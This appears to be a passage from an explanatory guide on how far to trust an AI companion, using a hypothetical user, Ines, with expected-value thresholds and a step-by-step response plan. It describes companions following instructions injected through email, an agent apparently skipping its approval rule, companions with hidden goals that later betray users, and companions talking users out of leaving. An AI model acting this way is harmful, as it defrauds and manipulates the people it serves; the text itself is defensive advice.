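Narrow permissions are the best protection against the fraudster's newsletter, because a companion that can't send mail can't forward a bank letter. Ines could give her companion a separate email address for bookings and deliveries and keep the companion out of her main inbox. She would lose some convenience, which lowers G. If backups and tighter permissions cut L to 50 and G from 10 to 8, the threshold would be 86.2%, still far below 99.0%.

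An approval step protects Ines only if the model can't skip it. The OpenClaw agent apparently lost its instruction to wait because the rule was only a sentence in the text the model read. A better design puts the rule in the program that sends messages or makes payments, so that it does neither until Ines taps a button. The screen should show the real recipient and amount, taken from the request itself, because a misled companion might describe a theft as a routine reply. People stop reading approval requests if they get 30 a day, so approvals should mainly cover actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

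A spending limit is also safer when a bank enforces it. A prepaid card with £50 on it protects Ines's savings from a companion that makes mistakes, follows a fraudster's instructions or behaves well for a year before betraying her. If the card refills automatically every month, though, she could lose £600 in a year without any payment looking large. Backups should also be outside the companion's control, since a backup it can delete along with the original provides no protection against it.

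None of these controls would have stopped the advice about Paul, because the companion only had to write a sentence and Ines acted on it herself. To check advice, she needs another person, and she should decide in advance when to ask one. She might do so before any payment over £500, any change to her medical treatment and any decision to end a friendship. She should describe the facts herself instead of forwarding the companion's summary, which may leave out the same things its advice did. She could have asked Paul himself why he cancelled.

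### What to do when suspicion arises

Someone who suspects her companion should stop further harm before she investigates, and save the evidence before she deletes anything. If money is already missing, she should call her bank at once, using the number on her card. Otherwise this order works well:

1. Disconnect. Ines should stop using the companion and end any task it is running. Closing the app may not be enough, because an agent can keep working on the provider's servers. She doesn't need to say goodbye, which could give the companion a chance to talk her out of leaving.
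2. Revoke access. She should open the settings of her mail, calendar and payment accounts and remove the companion there, because deleting the app can leave its access in place. She should change any password it knew and look for forwarding rules or scheduled payments that she didn't create.
3. Save records. These include the conversations, the notes in memory, the dates, the app's version and any suspicious email in its original form. Deleting the account too early could destroy her copy while the company keeps its own. De Freitas and colleagues cite research on platforms that hold users' data indefinitely.
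4. Verify. Ines should check her suspicion with the bank, the person concerned or an independent record, and can then run the tests that suit it. The companion's own confession or denial settles nothing.
5. Report. The provider needs to know about an injected email, because other users may receive it too. Theft is a matter for the bank and the police, misuse of personal data for a data protection authority, and manipulative design for a consumer regulator. If the companion sent messages in her name, she should also warn the people who received them.
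6. Decide whether to return.

The last decision depends on what she found. If the cause was a wrong note about Paul, she can correct it and keep using the companion. If it was an email with injected instructions, she should clear the companion's memory and require approval for outgoing messages before reconnecting her mail. If the provider tuned the companion to isolate her, changing the settings won't remove the provider's motive, and she has good reason to leave.

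Often she will find no clear cause, and then the threshold can help her decide. In the earlier example, where one companion in 1,000 had a hidden goal, a single sign lowered the probability of loyalty from 99.9% to 98.8%. That is too low for unrestricted access to her inbox but high enough for access with backups. A second independent sign would lower it to 87%, still just above the 83.3% that access with backups requires. A third would lower it to about 37%, and she should then give the companion no access to her mail.

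### The cost of too little trust

A user who refuses to trust a loyal companion can persist in that mistake for years, because she usually gets no sign of what she has missed. A user who trusts a disloyal companion may eventually discover the disloyalty.

*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* reports that bringing in an AI lowered payoffs by 3.5% in a trust game between strangers playing for small sums, partly because people were less generous in return when the AI had made the decision to trust them. Payoffs fell by 7.4% in a game where both players do best if both cooperate. A companion's user may have more at stake than money.

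De Freitas and others found that companions relieved loneliness, largely by making people feel heard. In one of their studies, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day over a week, which is too short to show whether the relief lasts. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial which found that, for some groups, investing in a companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. So G should include the comfort, minus what a user loses if the companion leads her to see less of her friends.

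Losing a companion can also hurt. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature in 2023, users reported reactions like grief. Cutting off a companion after one weak sign of disloyalty could be as painful for some people, which is a good reason to start by removing its access to accounts instead of ending all contact. The Replika users' reactions also show the risk of depending heavily on a companion, even one that never betrays its user, because the company that makes it can change it.

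Ines can keep most of the comfort and avoid most of the risk by judging each kind of trust separately. Suppose she values the evening conversations at 40 and a leak of what she says would be a loss of 100. The threshold for talking is then 71.4%. Talking and unprotected inbox access together have a gain of 50, a possible loss of 1,100 and a threshold of 95.7%. At a 98.8% chance of loyalty, the combination looks acceptable, with an average benefit of about 36. But the conversations alone have an average benefit of about 38, so she does better to keep talking to the companion without giving it access to her inbox.
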